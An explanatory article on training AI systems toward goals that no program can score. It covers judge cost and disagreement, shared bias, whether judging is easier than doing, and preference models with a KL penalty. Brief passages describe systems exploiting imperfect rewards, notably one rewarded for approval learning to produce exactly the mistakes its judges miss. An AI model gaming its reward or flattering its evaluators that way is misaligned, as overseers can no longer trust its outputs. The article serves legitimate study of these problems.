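# Generalising from simple, checkable objectives to fuzzy real-world goals

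## What separates a goal that a program can score from one that it cannot?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely, often repeating this millions of times. The method suits games, whose rules already supply a score, and it was behind some of the best-known AI results of the 2010s, in Atari games, Go and Dota 2. Since 2024, AI companies have used it on a large scale to train language models, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can mark the answers.

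Most of what people want from AI systems has no clear scoring rule. Nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether a conversation helped, whether a family will enjoy living in a room, or whether a space mission deserves its budget. Researchers don't yet know how to train systems towards goals like these, or whether skill learned on problems a program can score carries over to them. This also matters for safety, because training a system on a badly chosen score can make it very good at something nobody wanted.

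### Policy, reward, verifier, proxy

Researchers call the system being trained the policy. It maps a situation to an action, such as a board position to a move or a question to an answer. The number it receives is the reward. In Helen Toner's description of training a language model (*2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, 2025), the model gets a problem and generates a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that leads to a solution. The training procedure then makes similar chains of thought more likely if the solution is correct and less likely if it is wrong.

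Suppose the policy gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability π(*y*|*x*) and receives reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for it. Training searches for the π with the highest average reward. That average leaves out anything the developers want but fail to express in *r*.

A reward is distinct from the goal it represents. The true goal is what a person wants achieved, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. A verifier is a program that checks an attempt against a fixed standard. For example, a shop owner wants software that calculates the tax on every order correctly, so her programmer writes tests using fifty sample orders with known totals. The test suite is the verifier, and the share of tests passed is the proxy. The true goal also includes the orders nobody thought to test.

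In some domains, the proxy is almost the same as the goal. The rules of Go define winning, and winning is the player's goal. Mathematics comes close. Toner mentions rerunning the calculation or using a formal proof checker, a program that confirms each step of a proof. For code, she adds direct measurements, such as whether a program now runs faster.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

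*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, meaning that somebody can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. With a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Identifying the objects in a photograph is a less obvious example of a fuzzy task. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, but few people could write down the rule they use.

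The bus is a useful example because it is fuzzy but easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group because people can give a reliable training signal on it. They call a fuzzy task "hard-to-supervise" only when human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

"Systematically" is the most important word in that definition because averaging more judges' scores reduces noise but not bias. Suppose each judge's score for an output equals the output's real quality, plus a bias *b* that all judges share, plus noise that varies independently from judge to judge with standard deviation σ. Averaging the scores of *n* judges reduces the noise's standard deviation to σ/√*n*, so a hundred judges cut it to a tenth, but the bias is still *b*.

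Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted it, although evidence was lacking. Polling more of them would have given the same wrong answer with greater confidence. It took Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to make physicists give up the idea.

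How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who supervises it. Bowkis and colleagues propose studying tasks that a specialist can judge reliably but a layperson cannot. Researchers would look for ways to help the layperson, using the specialist's verdicts as an answer key.

The word "fuzzy" predates this paper, and its meaning has changed. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it for tasks where a programmer could not hard-code an adequate training signal or generate one with an algorithm. Her main example was health advice. The language model GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but no formula existed for scoring that advice.

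Bowkis and colleagues credit the contrast between crisp and fuzzy to Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who wrote about it in November 2024. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said fuzzy tasks "might not have one crisp, correct answer", but he also assumed that a ground truth exists "out there somewhere" and that trainers usually don't see it.

These usages differ slightly, so a task can be fuzzy in one sense but not in another. Cotra's depends on what signal is available for training, the AI Security Institute's depends on criteria and agreement, and Leike's allows for a truth that nobody can observe.

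### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Asking four separate questions about a task clears up much of the confusion over whether a program can score it. Does the task have a definite answer? Does checking an attempt take little effort? Is it safe to check? Do competent people agree on the verdict?

Toner argues that having a definite answer is different from being easy to verify, objecting to a common claim that the first reasoning models (language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step) did well where answers were clearly right or wrong. Whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. In contrast, many different poems could meet a list of formal constraints, and checking any one of them against the list is easy. Developers already train on tasks of this kind.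 Toner cites the Allen Institute for AI, which in November 2024 released training data asking for answers of a given length, or with or without particular keywords.

A goal is also harder to score when its results take a long time to appear. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives the example of a document on company culture. It is hard to say whether such a document is good, but it might eventually affect something measurable, such as profit. A firm could in principle use profit to score the document, but it would wait a long time for each score, and many other things would have affected profit in the meantime.

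Feedback also varies in how safe it is to collect. The most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish puts nobody at risk, but the results may not match what happens in a human body. Griffin sees a trade-off between directness and safety, and illustrates it with three ways to train an AI system to make money. The system could maximise the value of a virtual trading wallet, the value of a real one, or the valuation of a whole company by any legal means. Each successive goal measures real economic success more directly but carries more financial and legal risk.

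Finally, people can agree on an answer without any written criterion, as in the bus example, and they can agree on an answer that is false, as with the aether. The table below applies the four properties to a few questions.

| Question | Definite answer? | Cheap to check? | Safe to check? | Do people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does this poem meet the listed constraints? | Yes, though many poems pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
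| Will this reaction yield the substance? | Yes | No | Usually, in a laboratory | Yes, after the experiment |
| Will this new drug cure the patient? | Yes | No | No | Mostly, after a good trial |
| Does light travel through an aether? (asked in 1880) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, and wrongly |
| Which of these two living rooms is nicer? | Perhaps not | Yes, by asking | Yes | Often not |

A verifier can mark millions of attempts only if each check is cheap and safe and somebody has written down the standard. The poem shows that a task doesn't need a single right answer, and the reaction shows that having one isn't enough. Griffin suggests that a lack of safe feedback may be part of what people mean by "fuzzy", along with rewards that arrive too rarely. That is probably how people use the word, but it covers problems with different remedies. Money or a good simulator can make an expensive check affordable.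 Indirect tests can be a safer substitute for a dangerous check, though they measure the result less directly. None of these remedies helps with the living rooms, because the trainer first has to decide whose taste counts.

### How people judge work that has no score

Researchers routinely evaluate one another's work without a program, and they do it much better in some fields than in others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research into three grades by how people evaluate it.

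He calls the easiest grade "number go up", where the only question is whether a clear, quantitative metric improved. His standard example is a language model's loss on internet text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a document. Much of the work of making AI systems more capable has this form.

"Normal science" covers fields such as biology and physics. Evaluating work in these fields means judging whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret the result, and what is worth trying next. These questions are fuzzy, but Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of answering them, with clear progress over the years and much consensus among experts. He credits empirical feedback (wrong hypotheses tend to make predictions that fail) and formal methods like those of mathematics, which he also counts as normal science because of these methods. Evaluation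 is harder where empirical feedback and formal methods are weaker. For example, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments, so they fit curves to existing data.

In "conceptual research", an evaluator can only think about the work, argue about it and come to a view, and no later result shows whether she was right. Carlsmith gives philosophy, futurism and some political debate as the main examples. He believes these fields have made progress, but their persistent disagreements make him wary of relying on human evaluation there.

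He calls the picture highly simplified, and he does not conclude that machines must be worse at conceptual work. In 2025 he already found leading AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he notes that feedback on conceptual work doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. He worries that if people are poor judges of a kind of work, they will have trouble telling whether a machine does it well.

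Some work becomes easier to check over time. Until AI systems became capable enough, researchers could argue about some hypotheses of how these systems might deceive their trainers but could not test them. Developers can also score a fuzzy goal numerically, which improves the feedback even though the goal itself stays fuzzy. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimates whether a model behaves as its developers intend. An auditing program tries to draw the model into misbehaviour, and a judge model (a language model used for grading) scores the transcript. Leike calls the metric very imperfect but the best his team has.

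### Most real goals are mixtures

Programming is a common example of a checkable skill, but it is only partly checkable. Tests can show that code returns the right outputs for the cases they cover, but not that a software project's maintainers would accept it. That also depends on whether they can read the code, whether it fits the rest of the design and whether the project needs it. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking maintainers whether they would accept the code as one gold standard for grading. According to the post, benchmarks (standard test sets for AI systems) favour tasks on which models can steadily improve their scores, and therefore tend to overstate what models can do. The post supports this with anecdotal evidence that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

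Bowkis and colleagues find the same mixture of checkable and fuzzy parts in research tasks that seem clearly defined at first. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for situations that make another misbehave, produces a list of failures that can be counted. But the searching system also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret ambiguous episodes and how to present the results.

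Three examples will serve from here on, and each has a part that a program can score and a part that it cannot.

In dialogue, a program can check that a reply is under 200 words, follows a requested format and gets its arithmetic right. With a trustworthy reference, it can also check many dates and names. It has no comparable test for helpfulness. Someone who asks about a cough that won't go away may need reassurance, a list of possible causes, or a plain instruction to see a doctor today, and an entirely accurate reply can still offer the wrong one.

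In interior design, a program can use a floor plan and a price list to check that the door opens without hitting the wardrobe, that the walkway is as wide as the client asked, and that the furniture fits the budget. Taste is harder to score, because two good designers may disagree about the same room, and the client may not know her own view until she has lived there for a few months. Asking her on the first day is easy, but it measures only her first impression.

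For a space mission, engineers can calculate how much fuel a route requires and whether the loaded spacecraft is light enough for its rocket. The mission's scientific worth is harder to score, and judging it involves all three of Carlsmith's grades. The mass of an instrument is a number. Whether the instrument could detect a particular gas is a question for normal science. How much finding that gas would matter, compared with what a different mission might find elsewhere, is a largely conceptual question. Flying the mission would test its worth directly, but that is extremely expensive and may take years to give a result.

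Some checkable requirements, such as the door and the wardrobe, can be used as a filter, which leaves the fuzzy part of the goal as a choice among the options that pass. Other requirements are more flexible. A client may stretch her budget for a table she loves, or give up ten centimetres of walkway to keep it, so a program that treats these limits as fixed would be wrong. Even a fixed limit does not keep the checkable and fuzzy parts separate. If the instruments on a spacecraft are five kilograms too heavy, the excess is easy to calculate, but somebody still has to decide which measurement the mission can do without.

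## Why is a goal without an automatic score harder to train towards?

When no program can score an attempt, the training signal has to come from people's judgement or from waiting to see what happens in the world. Both can work, but they bring difficulties that a developer with a good test suite mostly avoids. Spending more money solves some of these difficulties but helps very little with others.

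### What a million judgements cost

Reinforcement learning goes through attempts quickly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a training run that used 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or 512 scored attempts per step. At that rate, a run reaches a million attempts in fewer than 2,000 steps. A program can score that many attempts for very little money.

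If a person marks a million attempts instead and spends five minutes on each, the marking takes about 83,000 hours, or about 42 years for someone working 2,000 hours a year. Five hundred people could do it in a month, so a rich company could afford it.

Professional work takes much longer to judge than a short reply, for which five minutes might be enough. For the OpenAI study *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked experienced professionals to compare the results. An expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work by an AI model, at a wage cost of $86. A million such reviews would take more than 900 working years and cost $86 million.

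Developers can often manage with far fewer judgements. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written in 2022 when he worked at OpenAI, reports that InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, took about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. Leike thought people could have labelled every episode by hand. OpenAI instead used the comparisons to train a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer and can score further attempts without more human judgements.

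### Judges who disagree

Two people shown the same pair of outputs often prefer different ones, so a trainer who wants to know which output people like better has to ask a sample. If a share *p* of people prefer the first output and *n* of them each make one independent comparison, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a preference rate near 50% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives

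*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

A margin of error of one percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons. Training doesn't require this precision for every pair, because a system can learn from single noisy comparisons of many pairs. But the noisier the comparisons are, the more of them it needs.

Experts agree on fuzzy work more often than chance would predict, though far from always. The graders in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives 70–80% for the people who labelled data for OpenAI, and 77% for committees that decided which papers to accept at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike considers the NeurIPS figure very high given how little time reviewers spend on a paper, but two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones.

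Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for chance agreement. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If committees accept a quarter of papers, the NeurIPS figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.39. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models as graders, cites kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 for people rating subjective text.

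Agreement also depends on which quality people are judging. In *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal-health assistant, experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.45 on whether answers were correct, 0.37 on whether they suited the local setting, and only 0.14 on how well they communicated. Some pairs of experts rated fewer than twenty of the same answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but it is unsurprising that experts agreed more about medical facts than about how to talk to a patient.

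Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in judgment rather than noise. A panel of experts rated conversational replies for *GrowLoop* (2026) and was unanimous on only about half. One rater might find a short reply cold, while another sees a proper respect for boundaries. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as a structural property of judging creative work. In these cases, an average rating doesn't measure what the trainer wanted to know. If half of all users want short replies and half want long ones, ten thousand comparisons will give a precise estimate of a 50% preference rate, but a system that compromises on medium-length replies may satisfy neither group.

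### Results that arrive late, or only once

For some goals, it takes a long time for success or failure to become clear. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

Hiring more judges doesn't remove this delay. Judges can work in parallel, but training steps happen in sequence, because the attempts in each step come from the policy that the previous step produced. If every result took a year, a run of 2,000 steps would take 2,000 years, however many attempts the developer made at once. The developer could take fewer, larger steps or train on records of past projects, but those records contain only what people have already tried, so they give little guidance about a new kind of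 plan.

A space mission may take a decade of work and fly only once, so a success is only weak evidence that the plan was good. Suppose a good plan succeeds 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60% of the time, and engineers think a particular plan is equally likely to be either. If the mission succeeds, their confidence that the plan was good should rise only from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)).

### Outcomes that nobody can safely try

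In the note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin applies the trade-off between direct and safe feedback to AI research itself. He asks whether AI systems could take over research on making AI safe (alignment research) as quickly as research on making it more capable. An idea for a more capable system is hard to judge in isolation, but it eventually raises or lowers benchmark scores, which are fairly safe to collect.

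Alignment researchers can't run the equivalent final test, which would mean deploying a misaligned superintelligence, observing the catastrophe and then correcting the system. They have to use less direct measures, such as whether research looks good to human evaluators, and Griffin doubts that optimising for that would be wise. If this difference in feedback persists as AI systems improve one another, he argues, automated alignment research could fail even though the problem was solvable in principle. He leaves open whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. He doesn't claim that automating capabilities research is safe, only that the danger there doesn't come from collecting the feedback.

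Everyday tasks have outcomes of this kind too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) mentions emails that a personal assistant should never write and a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients. A system learning a computer game can lose repeatedly because the game restarts, but an assistant with access to someone's email has to learn about the worst outcomes without causing them.

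Rare disasters are especially hard to measure by trial. To be 95% confident that disasters happen in fewer than one attempt in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive attempts without one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. If the system is much more dangerous than that, the test will probably cause a disaster.

Safe trials also let people recover from bad judgement. Experiments eventually led physicists to abandon the theory of the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues don't expect that alignment researchers can rely on the same kind of correction.

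### Errors that judges share

Averaging judges' scores does not remove a bias they all share, and the bias has a greater effect when judges vote. Suppose judges decide by majority between a correct answer and a wrong one that sounds more confident. If each judge independently has a 55% chance of picking the correct answer, a large panel will almost always be right, but if a shared preference for confidence lowers that chance to 45%, the panel will almost always be wrong.

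| Number of judges | Majority is right, if each judge is right 55% of the time | Majority is right, if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The trainer can't detect the problem by measuring how often judges agree, because two judges from the same panel agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), whether the panel is good or bad.

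Even a weak correlation between judges' errors limits how much averaging their judgments helps. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a hundred judges is only about as accurate as that of nine independent ones, and adding more judges can never make it more accurate than the average of ten independent ones.

Giving judges better information helps. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or ingredients that their makers claim. Buyers can take the pills and see how they feel, but they need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them. A buyer would learn more about the contents from one good laboratory test than from a million customer reviews. Errors that judges share are worse in AI training than in shopping, because a system rewarded for approval can learn to produce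 exactly the mistakes that its judges miss.

### One verdict on a long piece of work

If an editor reads a forty-page report and says only that it is poor, the writer doesn't know which page to fix. In reinforcement learning, this is the credit assignment problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to a result, such as which moves won a game of Go.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates how little information a single pass-or-fail verdict carries. Ord compares it with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text. Each token gives the model at most about 16 bits of information early on, and about 3 bits later. A verdict gives at most one bit, and a reasoning model might write more than 10,000 tokens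 before getting it. For the longest tasks of the time, Ord guesses at a million tokens or more. The verdict carries a full bit only when the system succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it carries about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every verdict is the expected failure.

Ord warns against reading too much into these numbers. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a developer can raise them by giving credit for partial success. Learning whether a task succeeded may also be more useful than learning the wording of a hasty internet comment. Reinforcement learning has worked well on mathematics and programming despite coarse feedback, so training can clearly succeed with few bits per token.

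In those domains, though, results take little effort to check. Suppose a choice early in a project raises the chance of final approval from 50% to 55%. Measuring that difference with a margin of error of five points takes about 770 projects with the choice and 770 without it. A computer can run 1,540 test suites at little expense. Experts would need about 2,800 hours to review that many projects at 109 minutes each.

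Experts can say more than yes or no. The graders in *GDPval* wrote detailed reasons for their rankings, and a comment such as "the costs on page 12 leave out tax" identifies the faulty step. But the expert has to find the fault first, which takes time and skill. Leike and colleagues see an advantage in letting people judge only the outcome, because the system then has to work out which actions produced it. The judge needs to know less, though training takes more attempts.

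### Is judging easier than doing?

The main reply to these difficulties is that people can judge many things they couldn't produce. In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that for many tasks, though not all, judging a result is easier than producing it, meaning that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If they are right, people could train systems to do work that people couldn't do themselves.

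Many examples support the view that checking work is often easier than doing it. A Sudoku takes a while to fill in but is trivial to check. Wei's essay adds that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to write, while any user can quickly see whether it works. Leike's later essay points to sports, where most spectators can tell who is winning but few could play at that level, and to smartphones, which buyers can compare without knowing how to build one.

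Computer scientists have a formal version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. For example, a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can be hard to find. In the worst case, the time known methods take grows exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are inherently harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

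In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. For a NeurIPS paper, Leike estimates more than 1,000 hours of writing and about 12 hours of reviewing. Both support the assumption that reviewing work takes less effort than doing it. But reviewing isn't necessarily reliable, since experts in *GDPval* disagreed on 29% of comparisons. It can also take too long for training. At 109 minutes each, a million reviews would take about 900 working years, even though each review takes only about a quarter as long as the task.

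Other tasks take as long to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, unless somebody already has the answer. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that people can make checking quick by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. But nobody can prepare an answer key for the design of a living room before the client knows what she likes.

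Judging work is sometimes harder than producing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay, for example, can take longer than writing the essay. Leike raises a similar doubt about code that may contain hidden malicious instructions. If reviewers can't safely run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

Long arguments are also hard to judge because a single bad step can ruin the conclusion. If each step of a hundred-step proof independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being sound. If exactly one step is flawed, a reader who checks twenty steps at random has a one-in-five chance of finding it. Bowkis and colleagues cite compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors that advanced models already make.

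Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as an exception to the rule that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Anyone can answer "yes" when asked whether a chemical is toxic, but checking that answer may take a whole investigation. They suggest asking for an explanation too, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. This works very well for some questions, such as "Is there a round trip through these towns?", where the explanation for a "yes" is the route itself.

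It works less well when the answer is no. Nobody knows a general method for giving a short, easily checked proof that a map has no such round trip. Similarly, an expert who says a program has a security hole can point to it for others to confirm, but one who says there are no holes has nothing comparable to point to.

A stated explanation may also leave out what drove the answer. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. They edited the model using each expert's professional background, then tried adding the criteria that the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria reduced the model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and helped slightly for one. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalising.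 The model was also small by current standards, and a stronger one might have made better use of the criteria. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that even a sincere expert can fully explain a judgement. For the bison-and-broccoli diet, even a full explanation could not replace the trial.

When people can't judge a result on their own, Leike and colleagues (2018) propose giving them AI assistants that people have trained on easier tasks. To judge a fantasy novel, a reader might use one assistant to summarise the plot, another to trace how the characters develop and another to assess the prose. The method depends on dividing the job well, because a system may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller jobs would still require difficult judgement,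 such as deciding how far one experiment's results apply to a different AI system. They think dividing the job is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true of alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

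## How does a preference model turn human judgements into a score?

A preference model is a neural network, separate from the policy, that replaces human judges for most of a training run. It takes an output and returns a single number, which is higher for outputs that people would probably like more. The policy is then trained to produce outputs that score higher.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a version of the method that researchers later adapted for language models. It works as a loop:

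1. The policy attempts the task, and the developers collect pairs of its attempts.
2. A person looks at each pair and says which attempt is better.
3. The developers fit the preference model to these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its outputs score higher with the preference model.
5. The changed policy makes new kinds of attempt, so people compare fresh pairs and the developers update the preference model.

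Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. They also found that the fifth step matters. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, systems playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### From choices to numbers

Most preference models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a score *r* and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one output to the other:

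P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score wouldn't change these percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Nobody tells the network what the scores should be. It starts with arbitrary ones, and training adjusts them to make the choices that people actually made more probable. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

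loss = −log P(the chosen output preferred to the rejected one)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training pushes the two scores with a strength proportional to the probability that the model gave to the choice she didn't make, which is 0.27 if she chose A, as expected, and 0.73 if she chose B.

If a hundred people compare A and B and 73 of them choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. The gap between the scores therefore measures how lopsided the vote was, not how much better A is. If everyone chooses one reply because it is very slightly clearer than another, the gap should still be enormous.

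Because one network scores every output, training on each comparison also changes the scores of outputs that nobody has compared. A model trained on many comparisons in which people rejected summaries for leaving out the main point can give a low score to a new summary with the same fault. This generalisation lets a limited number of judgements cover an unlimited number of attempts, but it can also introduce errors.

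Under the plain formula, one mistaken click on a pair whose scores differ by 6 gives a loss of about 6, which would pull the scores a long way towards the mistake. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which reduces the loss from the same click to about 3.

### The KL penalty

A preference model is most reliable on outputs similar to those that people have compared. Reinforcement learning, however, moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including strange outputs that score well only because the preference model is wrong about them. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. In the formula that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used for a system that summarises text, the reward for answering *x* with *y* is

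*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started as, and β scales the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero if they behave identically and grows as their behaviour becomes more different.

Suppose the starting policy would write a certain summary once in a thousand attempts, and the trained policy writes it once in fifty. The ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty for that summary is about 0.3 points. Writing it that often is worthwhile only if the preference model scores it sufficiently higher than the alternatives.

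The policy that maximises this reward on average has a simple form. Its probability for each answer is proportional to

π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2 and were equally likely at the start, the ideal policy with β = 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it gives it about 22,000 times as often. The more a developer trusts the preference model, the smaller the β they can choose. Under the formula, an answer with zero probability at the start stays at zero. Training of this kind changes how often the policy gives answers it could already give, so the result depends heavily on the starting policy.

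Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the ones the preference model was trained on. But the penalty can't correct a wrong score. When they weakened the penalty enough, people liked the summaries less even though the predicted preference kept rising.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

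In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues call the method reward modelling and describe it as a way to separate learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it. The preference model learns the goal from people, and the policy learns how to reach it by trial and error. For example, a client can teach a system which rooms she likes without knowing how to arrange furniture.

Separating the preference model from the policy helps developers diagnose failures. If a trained system designs ugly rooms, its developers can check how the preference model scores them. High scores mean that the system has learned the wrong goal, while low scores mean that the goal may be right but the policy isn't yet good at reaching it. Leike and colleagues also expected developers to benefit from progress in reinforcement learning by using a more capable policy in the same setup.

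They argue that a suitable reward function must exist, because if some possible behaviour is acceptable to the user, then some function rewards that behaviour above everything else. This is true, but the hard part is finding the function. For that, they explicitly assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. In support, they point out that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks have learned other concepts nobody can define, such as what distinguishes cats from dogs in a photograph. They leave out the question of whose preferences the system should learn.

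In practice, the two halves depend on each other more than the proposal suggests. People can only compare behaviour that some policy has produced, so a preference model's scores are useful mainly for behaviour similar to what it was trained on. A much more capable policy will do things that nobody has compared yet, so developers who pair one with an existing preference model will probably also need new comparisons.

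### Games, robots and a backflip

The first large experiments used tasks that already had a score, so the researchers could use that score to measure what the system had learned. Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the system. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task and asked them to compare video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer each comparison.

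On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the system did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of reinforcement learning with the real score. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the game's own score gives an untrained system little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

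The researchers then taught behaviour for which no score existed. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them after about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the feedback took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, combining the robot's rotation, height and speed. The formula produced backflips, but they looked less elegant than those learned from human feedback.

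Without the score, the researchers judged success by watching. They published videos so that readers could judge for themselves, but they had also given the feedback for the backflip, and no independent panel rated the result. Their judgement is reasonable evidence for a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise, but it would be much weaker evidence for a goal on which people disagree.

### Summaries and instructions

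Summarising is a fuzzier goal than doing a backflip because a good summary has to leave things out, and readers differ on what matters. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had included their own short summaries. They first trained language models to imitate those summaries. They then collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, trained a preference model on them, and used it to train the language models further.

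The researchers measured success by how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) won 61% of the time after training on preferences. A model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate won 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from the longer summaries that the preference-trained models wrote, but a larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length.

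A test of this kind depends on whose preferences it uses. In an earlier project, hired labellers and researchers had different ideas of quality, and the resulting summaries pleased only the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained the labellers to match it, using detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers.

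They also tested the preference model directly. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, changing "he left her" to "she left him", for example, the larger preference model chose the original 97% of the time. However, it was biased towards longer summaries. Labellers had edited some summaries to improve them, and when an edit also made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human evaluators.

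Labellers spent thousands of hours making the comparisons. The team could not afford to collect an equivalent quantity of high-quality human summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on better examples to imitate would have worked as well.

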